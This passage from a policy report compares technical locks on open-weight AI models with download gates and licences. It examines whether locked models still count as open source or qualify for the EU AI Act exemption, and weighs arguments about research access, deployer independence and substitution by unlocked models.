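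The larger problem is that both locks also hinder legitimate adaptation. They slow fine-tuning on all subjects, so a hospital that wants to teach the model its own style of clinical notes faces the same obstacle as one that wants to restore its coding ability. The developer could give trusted hospitals an unlocked copy, but any of them could pass it on. Neither lock withholds a task by itself, so the developer would have to combine it with a method that does, such as SecNeuron. Combining SecNeuron with DLR-Lock would take some redesign, because DLR-Lock replaces the neurons that SecNeuron encrypts.

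### Which promises each approach keeps

Of the approaches a developer could try now, attested hardware comes closest to keeping all three promises. It works by preventing the deployer from running the model independently, so Casper and colleagues don't count hardware-locked models as open-weight in the usual sense. They also doubt the method will be practical outside niche uses. It may suit a hospital that already runs secure servers, but probably not a remote clinic with a single computer.

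| Approach | Can the deployer open a barred task? | Can it keep access that has lapsed? | Can it rebuild the capability or pass it on? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecNeuron alone | Not without the key | Yes | It can pass on decrypted neurons; retraining is untested | Some accuracy on permitted tasks |
| SecNeuron in attested hardware (untested) | Not without the key | Not after renewal fails, if the hardware is secure | It can't copy the weights, but can share answers or train another model on them | New hardware, approval of updates and reliance on a key broker |
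| OML, ideal form | Not without a token | No | It can imitate the model after enough answers | A token for every question; no practical version exists |
| OML 1.0 | Yes | Yes, at the risk of a penalty | Yes, though public resale is risky | Fingerprinting and financial penalties |
| SOLID | Yes, because it doesn't separate tasks | Yes, unless the hardware also enforces expiry | Copying the hidden layers is harder | Secure hardware and less freedom to adapt the model |
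| Spectral deformation | Yes, because it withholds nothing | Yes | Retraining is slow only for people who don't know how to undo the lock | Slower fine-tuning for everyone |
| DLR-Lock | Yes, because it withholds nothing | Yes | Retraining cost at least 6.4 times as much in one test; one unlocked copy can spread | Lower accuracy, slower answers and costlier fine-tuning |

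## What is gained and lost by locking part of an open-weight model?

Developers already attach conditions to open-weight models, mostly through contracts. With a gated download, users must log in, accept terms or wait for approval before getting the file. A use-restricted licence lets people have the weights but forbids certain uses. A technical lock changes the file itself, so it also affects people who never read the contract.

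Google's open medical models have both a download gate and a licence. To download the first MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma models, a person logs in to the model-sharing site Hugging Face and clicks to accept the terms. The site processes requests immediately, so nobody checks whether the person is licensed to practise medicine. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* let recipients pass the model on if they include the agreement, mark any files they have changed and keep the use restrictions. Recipients must also seek authorisation from a health regulator where required. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids dangerous, illegal or malicious uses, among others, and Google reserves the right to change it.

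A software firm that used MedGemma to diagnose patients illegally would violate this policy, but the model would still work, and Google would have to find out before it could act.

| Condition | What it can enforce | Against whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated download | Who gets the file from the official source | People who can't find another copy | Before the download |
| Use-restricted licence | Limits on purpose, modification and redistribution | Recipients whom the developer can identify and sue | After the developer discovers a violation |
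| Technical lock | Whether a function works | Anyone without the key, including people who ignore contracts | Until someone shares the key or the unlocked weights, or retrains the skill |

A licence can also distinguish between uses that need the same neurons, which a lock can't do. For example, it could allow a hospital to diagnose its patients but not to predict illnesses to help an insurer set prices. A developer that locks a function would therefore still want a licence, which could also forbid sharing the key.

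### Is a partly locked model still open?

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires that anyone be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. A model whose diagnosis function needs a hospital licence doesn't meet this definition, because an unlicensed user has to ask permission and will be refused. Encrypting the Health neurons also prevents outsiders from studying or modifying them.

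The freedoms apply to parts of a system as well as the whole, so a readable part might qualify as open source by itself. A developer that used GRAM could delete the restricted modules and release the core as open source, if it also published the training code and a detailed description of the data. A Tiered Language Model is harder to classify. All its weights are readable, but the parameters that the definition requires a developer to release include "other configuration settings", and the secret key is arguably one of them. The developer would also have to describe all the training data, including the private data used to train the locked capability.

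Few models meet this standard even without a lock. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the training data information the definition requires. A lock would therefore make most open-weight models less open, but it wouldn't change their status, since they already don't qualify as open source.

The "open source" label still matters to buyers. The Open Source Initiative objects to companies that call their systems open source despite restrictive licences. An article on All Things Open, an open-source community site, rejects the term for any model that people need permission to download or use. A developer could accurately describe a partly locked model as, for example, "open-weight, with a locked diagnosis function".

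### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act is more permissive of gates. It exempts free and open-source models from some of the duties it imposes on companies that release general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an exempt developer doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

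The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who qualifies. People must be free to use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and its parameters must be public in a form that people can use and modify. The developer may verify users before they download the model, but without unfairly discriminating, for example by country of origin. The licence may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, but only in proportion to the risk and by objective criteria.

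The guidelines don't discuss locked parameters, so the table is an interpretation of how these conditions would apply.

| How the developer releases the model | Likely status |
|---|---|
| All weights readable, with a licence that forbids unlicensed diagnosis for safety reasons | Perhaps exempt, if the restriction is fair and proportionate |
| All weights readable, but diagnosis requires a separate commercial licence | Not exempt |
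| Health neurons encrypted in the public file | Probably not exempt, even if hospitals get the key free, because the public can't use or modify those parameters |
| A complete public model, with a diagnosis module sold separately | Public model probably exempt, because the guidelines allow optional premium versions |
| A Tiered Language Model with a secret key | Unclear, because the weights are public but the second arrangement isn't |

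An access rule that admits hospitals but not equally qualified clinics might not meet the requirement for objective criteria, and one that recognises only American licences might count as discrimination by country. The European Commission (2025) also treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the data is used only for the model's security and brings no commercial gain. A developer that scans physicians' identity documents to sell them a feature would probably not qualify for this exception.

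A developer that lost the exemption would have more paperwork but could still release the model. The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A lock wouldn't take a model out of this category, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as evidence that a model poses no systemic risk.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers.

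### The case for locks

A lock can make a model more or less available, depending on what the developer would otherwise have done. El Feghali and colleagues have in mind a developer that would otherwise suppress a sensitive capability for everyone or keep the capable model on its own servers. A locked release from that developer lets the public download a general model and lets qualified deployers use the sensitive capability privately. If the developer would otherwise have released the full model's weights without a lock, locking only restricts access to the sensitive capability.

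Cheng and colleagues argue that both hospitals and developers would benefit. A company that serves a closed model can filter a hospital's requests, alter the answers or replace the model without the hospital's consent. A downloaded copy doesn't change, and patient records stay in the hospital. However, the ideal form of OML would undermine this independence, because the hospital would need the owner's permission for every question.

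Cheng and colleagues also worry that open-weight models will attract too little investment if their creators can't charge for them. A developer could sell a locked function and give the rest of the model away, much as He and colleagues propose selling features of a served model. Open models are only about four months behind closed ones by Mozilla's figures, so developers have found reasons to publish strong models without such locks. This weakens the investment argument somewhat, but it doesn't show that developers will keep publishing such models, or that a small company without other income could afford to.

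### The case against locks

Locked parts of a model are hard for outsiders to check. Casper and colleagues list wider research among the main benefits of open weights. They cite DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a nearly state-of-the-art model. If only licensed hospitals could run a model's diagnosis function, a university researcher couldn't test whether it missed more heart attacks in women than in men. The developer could issue keys to researchers, but it would then decide who could evaluate its model. An independent body could instead issue the keys, under a policy that admits qualified researchers.

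A lock also gives the developer power over deployers. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease on their phones, and a Swiss consortium that released a national model. "None of them asked permission, and none of them could have rented this," he writes. He is defending open models in general, but his point about permission applies to locks, because a hospital that needs a key has to ask the developer for it.

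The developer's power over users grows as the lock improves. If the developer raises the price or goes out of business, a hospital keeps whatever SecNeuron has already let it decrypt, but it would lose access to a model that relies on an expiring key. The hospital could ask for a contract under which an outside custodian keeps issuing keys if the developer fails, though it would still depend on the custodian.

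The loss of unplanned uses is harder to remedy. Google's *Real-world clinical applications* lists projects built on its open medical models, including Visilant's eye-care project in India and an offline version of MedGemma that Crane AI Labs made for health workers in rural Uganda. Under the rule (Institution = Hospital) AND (Licence = True), a software developer such as Crane AI Labs would probably not have received a key.

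A policy can't admit a kind of user that its author never considered. Supporters of locks could reply that the developer can add another attribute later, such as "approved health project", but the developer would hear little about the projects that its lock had prevented, so it would have little reason to revise the rule.

### When an unlocked model is just as good

A lock keeps a capability only from people who can't get it elsewhere. Medical capabilities, for instance, are available in MedGemma 2, an open model that Google released on 3 December 2026 for use on servers or offline devices (Mohta and Golden, *Introducing MedGemma 2*, 2026). Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026) reports that the model can consult patients' records, calculate clinical scores and cite the guidelines it relies on. Its small version answers 82.3% of questions correctly on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing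 exams, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor.

An exam score doesn't show how well the model diagnoses real patients. But someone without a medical licence can get a list of possible diagnoses from an open medical model, so locking diagnosis in a general model of similar ability would do little to stop them.

This substitution argument is weaker for skills that only the best closed models have. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the leading open-weight models on a general index. On 3 December, the gap was 93 days for the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon Ergo. Developers may have reached those scores earlier with private models.

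The gap is larger for cybersecurity, at six to seven months. Barry compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, with earlier closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) include the result in their October summary in *The Epoch Brief*.

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of its newest closed model with the hacking skill locked. If the gap stays the same, an unlocked model with comparable skill should appear six or seven months after the closed model came out. If the developer waits three months before publishing the weights, the lock delays access by only three or four months. If free models already match the skill, the lock adds no delay.

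A delay of a few months could be valuable if software companies use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. But the lock has to last that long, and retraining might defeat it within hours. If a skill is dangerous and beyond what existing open models can do, leaving it out of the released weights is safer than locking it inside them.

The average gap can also be misleading, because a skill learned from private data, such as a hospital group's own records, may have no public substitute for years. The available substitutes also differ between users. A criminal can choose any model, while a hospital may have rules against Chinese models or lack the hardware for the largest ones. And if every developer leaves a function unlocked because the others have, the reasoning is circular. A law or joint agreement could get developers to lock the function in new models, but not in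 copies that people already have.

Because a lock may prevent misuse for only a few months, a developer could promise to publish the key once comparable unlocked models exist. Casper and colleagues discuss staged deployment, in which a developer gives partial access first and watches for unexpected uses before a full open release. A temporary lock would apply the same idea to weights people have already downloaded, and it would limit how much the lock hinders research and unplanned uses.

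### Compliance and sales

The substitution argument matters less when a lock is meant to help an organisation follow rules. A hospital may want a model that can't write software on its network, or a developer may need to withhold a diagnosis function in countries where no regulator has authorised it. Both can still comply if someone else offers an unlocked model. The lock can also be weaker, because a hospital that wants to comply won't try to retrain the locked skill. But the hospital needs good evidence that the skill is off, and next-token accuracy can't provide it.

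For sales, a substitute limits the price. A deployer compares the locked function with the best free alternative and with the cost of getting around the lock, including the legal risk:

highest price = the smaller of (value of the locked function − value of the free alternative) and (cost of getting around the lock)

Suppose a locked diagnosis function is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital, and a free model would provide $80,000 of that value. The hospital would pay at most $20,000 for the function, or $5,000 if bypassing the lock cost that much. If a better free model provided $95,000 of the value, the hospital would again pay at most $5,000, however strong the lock was. Developers can therefore charge more for functions that free models do poorly, or for a package that includes support, regulatory authorisation and someone to hold responsible when the model is wrong.
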